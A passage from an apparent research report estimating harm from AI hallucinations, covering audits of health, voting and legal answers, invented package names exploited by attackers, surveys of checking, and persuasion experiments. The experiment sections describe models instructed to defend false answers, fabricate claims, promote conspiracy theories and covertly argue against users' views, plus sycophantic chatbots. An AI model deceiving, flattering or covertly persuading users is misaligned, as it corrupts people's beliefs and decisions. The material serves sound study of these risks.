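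The overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, not for errors. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in answers to 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained medical safeguards, compared with 7% of Featured Snippets, an older Google feature that displays a short answer above the search results.

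### Voting rules and legal research

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested how accurately six AI models answered questions about voting before the 2026 US midterms. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, asked each model 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search available. They graded the answers against official sources and found that 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

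Not all of these errors would harm a voter. Every model, in at least one language, wrongly stated that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ended that rule in 2025. A voter who believed this would probably just write the date more carefully. Five of the six models also stated that Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have five business days after the election to fix the problem. That deadline was outdated, and the law for 2026 allowed only five calendar days. Someone who relied on the old rule could act two days too late and lose their vote. Because most of the models made this same error, asking a second chatbot would probably not have helped.

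The models did much better when the question contained a false claim. They refuted 91% of English prompts built around disputed claims, such as voting machine fraud, and endorsed only 1%. Journalists have debunked many of these claims at length, so a model has plenty of corrections to draw on, but few people write articles about details such as Arizona's signature deadlines.

In States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error in autumn 2025, but neither made any in 402 responses in early 2026. Part of Google's improvement is an artefact, because during the second round Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links, which contain no statements to get wrong. The second round also covered three states instead of six. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. ChatGPT's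 main fault was leaving things out, and 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete.

States United asked common questions, such as how to register, while de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes and asked about exceptions. That may explain most of the gap between 0% and 12%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in an October update, after both tests, that ChatGPT now included official voting data, so the answers voters received just before the election may have been better.

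AI legal research tools search a database of real cases before answering, which should reduce errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures cover much more than the invented citations seen in court filings.

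Those products are now old, and more recent legal tests measure something different. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks that gives no credit to any work containing a material hallucination. That rule makes sense for a brief that a lawyer might file. But the benchmark tests general AI models, not the commercial research tools, so it cannot show whether the rates of 17% to 33% have fallen.

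### How the questions and the definition move the rate

The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check, compared with only 4 of the 9 responses that brought up the rule when answering broader questions about voting by mail. A benchmark of narrow questions may therefore underestimate how often people receive misleading answers to the vaguer questions they tend to ask.

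The definition of an error has an even larger effect. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The rate in the EBU and BBC study varies similarly, rising to 81% when minor problems are counted, as Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports. The table shows how much the rate can vary within a single audit.

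| Audit | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | 20% had major accuracy problems | 81% had a problem of any size |
| Oumi, search summaries | 9% gave a wrong answer | 61% were wrong or not fully supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues, health summaries | 6.6% failed a general check for errors | 22.2% made a claim physicians had warned against |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting in English | 12% were outdated or inaccurate | 29% were outdated, inaccurate or incomplete |
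| Bloomberg Government, elections | 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |

The lower figures are usually the better starting point for *p*, because the higher ones include answers that were true but incomplete or poorly sourced. The health audit is an exception, because its higher figure comes from checking more closely for harmful claims. A reasonable guess is that *p* is around one in ten for difficult questions about health, voting and the news, and much lower for common questions with stable answers. The one-in-ten figure is higher than the 2% in the worked example, but auditors pick difficult questions on purpose. Nobody has published the error rate on a random sample of the questions people ask when they have a decision to make, which would settle the value of *p*.

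### Names of software that doesn't exist

Some false statements cause harm through software. Programmers often install packages, bundles of ready-made code that anyone can publish in a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). When a coding model invents a package name, a programmer who tries to install it normally gets an error message and loses little time. But an attacker can register the name with malicious code, as in OWASP's scenario, and the programmer then installs that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

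Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in their responses did not exist, depending on the model. Spracklen and colleagues had used the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Commercial models have therefore improved only a little, while DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new test, now has a similar rate of 4.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of the five, and agents that look packages up before using them may do better.

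Counting rules affect these results too. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as errors. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code, so a simple comparison with the registry flags the second name as invented. Refusals also change the models' ranking. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the names it mentioned, but it had the smallest share of responses containing an invented name because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

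An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly, and some names do recur. Of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, 104 were invented by all five models. These 104 made up less than 5% of the distinct names but about 42% of all the times a model used an invented name. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names. If so, one developer cannot fix the problem by retraining its own model, because other developers' models would keep suggesting the same names.

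So far, few people seem to have exploited this. Over about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%), and at least one carried malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, yet outsiders registered the published names no more often than the rest, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

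Checking that a package exists, or that it installs successfully, is not enough protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Some test prompts were designed to bait the models, so the figure may not hold for ordinary programming.

In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, describes a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened version of a real one. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas thinks that attackers are already exploiting invented names but concedes that nobody can prove what they intended. A programmer could also shorten the name from memory, without an AI. Malware exists under names that models invent, but neither Churilov nor Durnas traces an infected computer back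 to a model's suggestion.

The best evidence that people would install such a package comes from a harmless test that Durnas describes. A researcher uploaded an empty package to PyPI under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the faulty installation command into its public instructions.

### When nobody reads the answer

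An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. A coding agent, for example, may choose, install and run a package without asking anyone. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, traced one invented package name to a batch of 47 machine-written instruction files for agents, which apparently nobody had reviewed. Other programmers copied the files, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 online code repositories. Eriksen registered it with a harmless placeholder before an attacker could. The package then got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. Download counts don't show who or what made the request, but the files included instructions to install the package, and there was no other obvious reason to want an empty one.

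When an agent acts alone, it acts on its own output, so the chance *c* that an uncaught error changes a decision rises to nearly 1. The chance *d* of catching the error then depends entirely on automatic checks. In the worked example, 3% of false answers led people to a worse decision. To match that rate, an agent would need checks that caught 97% of its errors.

Software can reach that level for some errors. An attempt to install a package that doesn't exist fails every time, which makes *d* practically 1. Once an attacker registers the name, the same command succeeds and *d* may fall to almost 0, although the model's output hasn't changed. An error rate measured while the name was unregistered would not indicate that this could happen.

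Agents also take many steps, and a later step can build on an earlier mistake. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of introducing an uncaught error, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This calculation is a reason to test whole tasks rather than a forecast, because real agents may correct some of their own mistakes.

### What an error rate leaves out

None of these tests measured what a reader believed or did. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head, and the overview says to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advise. The overview would get the same grade whether the parent followed the instruction and had a bad night or ignored it and phoned the doctor.

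Error rates also don't separate glaring errors from the subtle ones that people tend to miss. Citations may not help readers spot the subtle ones. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how well it scored for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

None of the audits graded the ordinary search results a person might have read instead. Agnoli and colleagues came closest, finding that the pages cited in AI Overviews scored slightly lower than the top search results on four of six measures of credibility. But they did not check how often those search results were false, so their audit cannot establish the net effect of access.

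## Surveys and usage records on who relies on AI answers and who checks them

Surveys and records of online behaviour provide only indirect evidence about the number of consequential uses (*N*) and the chance that someone catches an error in time (*d*). Most surveys, for example, count people rather than uses, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a year can look the same as someone who asks ten a day.

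### How many people ask

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In June, Pew asked about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% of adults chose at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter had tried to find the cause of symptoms, and 15% had wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor.

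| Age | Use chatbots at all (February) | Use them for health (June) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 44% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 40% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 32% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 17% |

Older people use chatbots less, but those who do use them seem at least as likely as younger users to ask about health. Dividing the second column by the first gives 74% for people aged 65 and over and 67% for people under 30. These ratios are rough because the two surveys asked different questions, four months apart. Older people also tend to be sicker and take more medicines, so a wrong answer may harm them more.

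Estimates of how many people use AI for health vary with the wording of the question. In an earlier Pew survey described by Healthcare Dive, just over 20% of adults used chatbots for health at least sometimes. A Gallup survey in late 2025 found that one in four people used AI for health, according to HealthDay (2026). In a March poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 32% had asked AI about their health in the past year. These results are compatible, because questions about any use also count people who asked only once. How often people ask matters more for *N*, and frequent use is rising. A KFF (2026) poll in May found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

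Of the roughly 270 million adults in the US, 15%, or about 40 million, have used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. If each does so once a year, *N* for this decision is 40 million a year. Audits find false statements that matter in roughly one in ten answers to difficult questions. At that rate, four million of the 40 million answers would be dangerous to rely on. The rate is probably lower for everyday symptoms, but even 1% would mean 400,000 such answers.

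Fewer people ask chatbots about the news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey of dozens of countries, found that 10% of people do so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, and the heaviest users of other news were also the most likely to use chatbots, so many chatbot users may see a report that contradicts a false answer. In the US, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that 4% of adults often get news from chatbots, 15% sometimes do, and 20% rarely do. A British survey found that 13% of eligible voters had used AI for election information.

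### What people ask for

Conversation records show what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. By July 2025, OpenAI was reporting 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from about 700 million users. Its researchers classified 49% of messages as asking for an explanation or answer, rather than asking ChatGPT to do a task or expressing a feeling. That is nearly nine billion messages a week. If only one in a thousand of those concerned a decision that a false answer could make worse, *N* would be about nine million a week for ChatGPT alone.

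*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), the source of those OpenAI figures, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025. Two language models classified the users' messages. Politics, defined broadly to include taxes, courts, immigration and public services, came up in 3.9% of conversations. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% expressed or argued for an opinion.

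In the largest dataset, from public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their conversations, politics came up in 3.3% of conversations. Of these political conversations, 4.8% concerned elections and voting, and 18.7% concerned government services. That is about one in 630 of all conversations for elections and one in 160 for government services, so a false answer about a benefit claim may reach people more often than one about polling hours. Someone who asks for a summary of an official letter could check it against the letter, but people often ask because they can't follow the original or don't want to read it.

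Politics came up more often in Sub-Saharan Africa (5.8% of conversations) than in North America (2.3%). Zu suggests that AI may replace political information that is scarce, censored or distrusted, though in some places the people who have access to AI are also unusual. If Zu is right about scarcity, these users have less to check an answer against and will catch fewer errors. But the information they would otherwise rely on is also worse, so AI could still leave them better informed.

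None of the three datasets is a representative sample. Politics came up in 18.7% of the conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, more than five times the rate in the largest dataset. Sorting messages by purpose was also imprecise. Human coders and the model assigned the same purpose to only 64% of the messages that both considered political. Zu studied the questions, not the replies, so it didn't measure how many people received a false answer or what they did with it.

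### What people say about checking

Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries about AI answers in search results. Of those who had seen one, 33% said they always or often clicked on its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Many also said they verified answers about health or politics. People who get news from chatbots report more clicking. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. People who used chatbots for news were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to give verification as a reason for clicking.

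Other surveys give lower figures. In a British survey for an association of publishers, one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% said they regularly checked chatbots' answers and 35.5% said they rarely or never did, though 89.5% considered checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility. In another commercial survey, only about 12% rarely or never verified answers, according to a press release in the National Law Review, *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*. The 35.5% and 12% figures are for almost the same answer, so the large gap between them is a reason not to rely on either. The press release also reports that 72% of AI users check answers on Google, where the first thing they see may be another AI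 summary.

For health questions, seeing a doctor is a more useful check than clicking a link. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later saw a health professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some would have gone anyway, so the visit wasn't necessarily a check on the answer. The people most at risk from false reassurance are among those who didn't go. About 12% of all adults, and 21% of adults under 30, asked AI about their physical health and didn't see a professional afterward.

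Most of that 12% may have had a minor complaint or a correct answer. For others, the alternative to AI may have been no advice. Among people under 30 who had used AI for health, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. AI may help or harm these people the most, depending on whether its answers are correct.

### What people click

In browsing records, people click on sources much less often than the surveys suggest. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page contained an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview.

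The 1% of visits is hard to reconcile with the 33% of people who said they always or often clicked. Even if that third had opened a source for only one overview in ten, and everyone else had never opened one, the rate would have been about 3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey covered six countries, and Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the pages some days after the searches. But people probably overestimate how often they click, perhaps because they remember the few times they did.

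An experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) ruled out the possibility that the difference between 8% and 15% simply reflects the kinds of searches that produce an overview. Agarwal and Sen gave a browser extension to 1,065 US adults who used Google on a desktop computer. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid the overviews for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible. The share of these searches without any such click was 54% with the overview hidden and 72% with it visible.

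These clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. On an ordinary results page, people usually click to find an answer, not to check one they already have. An overview therefore mainly replaces reading a web page, and whether this leaves people worse informed depends on whether the overview or the page is more accurate. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that a search without a click can be a success, because the person may have found the answer on the results page. But a search can also end without a click because a false answer convinced the reader, and click data can't distinguish the two cases.

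Even so, the low click rates limit how much of *d*, the share of false answers that people catch, can come from reading sources. The threat model's worked example set *d* at 70%. If people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits and on another result in 8%, they could catch at most 9% of errors that way. The other 61 percentage points would have to come from what people already know, the text visible on the results page, or a later check, such as asking a pharmacist. People may click more when the stakes are high, as many told the Reuters Institute, but these click records don't separate searches about medicines from searches about films.

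### Checking at work

Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work. This figure covers every occupation and includes both nurses who tidy up an email and nurses who look up a dose. When a clinician, lawyer or official is deciding for somebody else, looking up information matters far more than editing text.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only 33% of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share ranged from 25% in the UK to 44% in Argentina. The survey measured people's opinions of newsrooms rather than how often journalists check. Employers can require staff to verify AI answers, but a rule raises *d* only if people follow it. In the F-Secure results, three times as many people accepted responsibility for checking as regularly did it, which suggests that a signed policy is weak evidence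 of checking. An employer would learn more from recording which answers staff checked and how many errors they found.

### Uses and errors that surveys miss

Surveys may miss some AI use because people don't always know they have used it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results and another 10% weren't sure. The 10% may understate how many people don't know whether they have seen AI summaries. When Agarwal and Sen asked participants whether anything about their search page had changed, over 95% of those whose AI overviews had disappeared said no or were unsure.

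This makes *N* larger than surveys of chatbot use suggest. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, about twice as many as had asked an AI tool, and many of those searchers probably saw an AI summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that a question in ordinary language is far more likely to produce a summary than a few keywords, and suggests that inexperienced searchers may therefore see more summaries.

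Confidence doesn't show that people can spot errors either. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. Regular users may have learned what to look for, but confidence can also grow without any improvement in judgement, because someone who never discovers an error will count the answer as a success.

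Asking people in a survey whether they have seen a hallucination has the same problem, because they can report only the errors they noticed. In the worked example, people caught 14,000 of the 20,000 false answers and missed 6,000. The survey could count at most the 14,000, plus any others that people discovered after acting on them, but most of the damage comes from the 6,000. If people became less careful and caught only 40% of the false answers, they would notice 8,000 and miss 12,000. Reports of hallucinations would fall by more than 40% while the number of uncaught errors doubled.

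## Experiments on whether false AI answers leave people misinformed

Experiments can detect errors that survey respondents would miss, because researchers know which statements are false and can measure what people believe before and after using AI. Some experiments compare people who use a chatbot with people who use a search engine to measure the net effect of access to a chatbot. In others, researchers insert false answers on purpose (seeded errors) to measure their effect.

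### Chatbots compared with internet search

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured the net effect of chatbot access on political knowledge. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had recently asked one about politics or current affairs, or 13% of eligible voters. The 13% may be too high, since only 9% picked chatbots from a list of places where they had found political information, compared with 54% for television. Among those who had asked a chatbot about politics, 87% thought its answers were accurate, but they may have missed the errors.

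Luettgau and colleagues recruited another 2,858 UK residents online for the trials. In the main trial, 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine without AI features. Each person researched two issues, chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The other two issues served as a comparison, because answers can change when people take the same test twice.

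Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about each issue on a scale from 1 to 7. One true statement was that housing asylum seekers costs the UK more than £8 million a day. One false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years and now exceeded 100,000.

Both groups became better informed. Chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. The difference between the groups almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for the issues people had not researched. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and the two groups differed by only 0.02. Chatbot users took 18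 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search users.

This result doesn't prove that chatbots and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots' benefit could be smaller than search's by about a third of the 0.26, or larger by half of it. Even at the bottom of that range, chatbot users would have learned something.

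The test's answer key is doubtful for some statements. One statement marked false is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but some researchers have claimed this. Another, marked true, is that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, which is about right for electricity but not for all energy. A chatbot that got these points right would have lowered its users' scores. Both groups took the same test, so such statements are more likely to have hidden a difference between the groups than to have created one.

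In another study, of 1,711 people, researchers told some versions of GPT-4o to agree with the user's beliefs and others to argue for one side. Neither instruction left people worse informed than ordinary GPT-4o did. But the researchers also told the persuasive version to use only true information, so the study did not test a chatbot that argues with falsehoods. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found some harm from agreeable chatbots when people talked to one while trying to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. The different tasks may explain the different results, because a chatbot that flatters someone about immigration can still supply facts from its training text, which does not contain the hidden rule.

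AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable for familiar political issues like the four in its trial. Journalists, think tanks and officials have written about those issues for years, so the main facts probably appeared many times in the models' training text. Kalai and colleagues' account predicts more hallucinations about facts that rarely appear there, such as the details of a town council's budget. The trial didn't cover breaking news either, and its chatbots would probably have done badly on that because they had no web search.

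The trial also measured beliefs straight after participants did their research, so we don't know what either group remembered a month later. If a chatbot had badly misinformed one person in fifty about one statement, the group's average would hardly have moved. Chatbots now search the web and make fewer errors than they did during the trial, and search engines often put an AI summary above their results, so the same trial today would partly compare one AI tool with another.

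### When the assistant argues for a wrong answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, deliberately made an assistant give wrong answers, whereas Luettgau and colleagues left the chatbots to make their usual errors. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if scaled down to the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

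Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, one at a time, and answered each again. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer in that conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

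| Experiment | Participant's view of the last question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Someone who is unsure may switch answers by chance. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people would have done so in the first experiment, but only about 3% in the third.

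The third experiment, with 420 students, provides the most evidence about misinformation. The last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and every assistant argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong talked 48% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. That gap could easily be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not detectably protect people from a fifth. With feedback, the figures were 21% for the assistant that had always been wrong and 67% for the one that had always been right.

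The 67% figure is the most worrying one for users of ordinary chatbots, which are right much more often than wrong. People who check some answers will find that most are correct, and they may then be the easiest to mislead when one is wrong. This fits the threat model's prediction that a more reliable system can make its users less careful.

Some participants noticed the errors and relied on the assistant anyway. In the second experiment, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to estimate how often the assistant had been wrong. The average was 4.0 for the assistant that was always wrong and 3.0 for the one that was always right, yet people accepted the two assistants' last answers equally often. In the first experiment, people rated the reliability of the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 and still accepted its last answer 61% of the time. A survey asking these people whether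 they trusted the assistant would have understated their risk of accepting its false answers.

The assistant's arguments also made it more persuasive. In the third experiment, half of the participants saw a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. These messages changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. But a conversation can also reveal that an argument is weak. Across all four experiments, when people were 90% confident in their original answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, so true arguments may be little more persuasive than false ones in the conversations where a hallucination could do the most harm.

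In the fourth experiment, the adviser was sometimes another participant instead of the AI. Over all five conversations, people accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In the last conversation, they accepted human advisers' answers 65% of the time when the answers were true and 33% when they were false. For the AI, the rates were 78% and 63%. The gap between true and false answers was therefore smaller for the AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

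These results give a rough upper limit on how much a hallucination could mislead people, but they don't measure the effect of actual hallucinations. The assistants were instructed to defend false answers, and they gave in during only 8% of the conversations where they had one to defend. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has no such instruction and may correct itself when someone questions it. The questions were also hard puzzles, and participants earned nothing extra for a right answer. The researchers told them not to look anything up, so they could catch an error only from what they already knew or could work out. In ordinary life, a pharmacist, a leaflet or a second website would also help people catch errors. On the other hand, participants had an answer of their own to defend, which many people who consult a chatbot do not.

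The conversations also contained a few genuine hallucinations. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in 23 (about 5%) of the conversations in which it argued for the truth. Eleven of these were about the billiard ball, and the model repeatedly gave the wrong height for Mount Everest on an Earth shrunk to that size. In one example it gave about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Anyone who believed this would have been misinformed about Everest despite having the right answer to the question.

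### Why both results can be true

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference between chatbots and search, while Jones and colleagues found that a wrong assistant could change many people's minds. These findings are compatible because Luettgau and colleagues measured the net effect of access to chatbots, while Jones and colleagues measured the effect of a false answer. The chatbots in the first trial made errors at their natural rate (*p* in the threat model), which was probably low on such familiar issues. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, *p* was 100%. If false answers are rare, they can mislead most of the people who receive them and still barely change the average across all users.

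A person who readily accepts what a chatbot tells them will pick up its correct answers as well as its errors. Search users, meanwhile, come across false web pages and misread true ones. So even a very persuasive chatbot can leave its users as well informed as a search engine would.

Chatbots could leave people worse informed on a subject where their answers are often wrong and the correct answer is easy to find elsewhere. Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature on a mail ballot may be such a case, since five of the six models in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit gave the old rule. Luettgau and colleagues' result can't be applied to questions like that.

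The trial with search covers everything from the question to the belief without separating the steps, while Jones and colleagues isolate one step, whether someone rejects a false answer without outside help. Among people who were sure of a correct answer and had no feedback, about 44% gave it up. Neither study measured whether a changed belief changed a decision, so their results are much more useful for estimating *d*, the chance of catching an error, than *c*, the chance that an uncaught error changes what someone does.

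### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Persuasion experiments can help show whether falsehood itself changes minds because they produce so many false claims, although a model told to persuade is not simply hallucinating when it invents a statistic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. In the experiment, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and professional fact-checkers graded a sample to validate its ratings. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

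The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Further training had a similar effect. The March version moved opinion 3.5 points more than an August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. A participant would therefore have met six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

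The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims of any kind, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones added anything. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to supply facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

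Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, changed accuracy by much more. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. About 23% of its claims in favour were clearly false. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, that share fell to 6% and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories lowered belief about as much as before.

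False claims therefore seem to matter more when the conclusion is false. A model can find true arguments on either side of a debate about housing policy, so adding false ones may make little difference, but it has far fewer true arguments for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model more cautious in tone, so the drop may not be entirely due to fewer false claims. The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a model can promote a false belief with mostly accurate claims if it selects them to mislead.

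A hallucinated answer to a factual question is more like the conspiracy theory than the housing debate, because there is little good evidence for it. But a hallucinated answer is usually a sentence or two long, whereas the models in this study made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation. Fewer claims may be enough to persuade someone asking a factual question, because they may have no earlier opinion about the answer.

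Neither persuasion study shows whether people came to believe the individual false claims. Someone could finish a conversation with their opinion on rent control unchanged but believing a false figure for average rents. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later, which is evidence that a whole conversation can have a lasting effect. People might forget a single wrong figure sooner, or believe it for years because they have no reason to reconsider it.

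People outside experiments rarely have such conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This had little effect on users' political views. Few users raise any particular political topic, so a chatbot has few chances to covertly change their views on it. Hallucinations aren't limited in this way, because they occur in answers to questions that users chose to ask. The finding is therefore more reassuring about political manipulation than about wrong answers on medicines.

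### Detail and confidence

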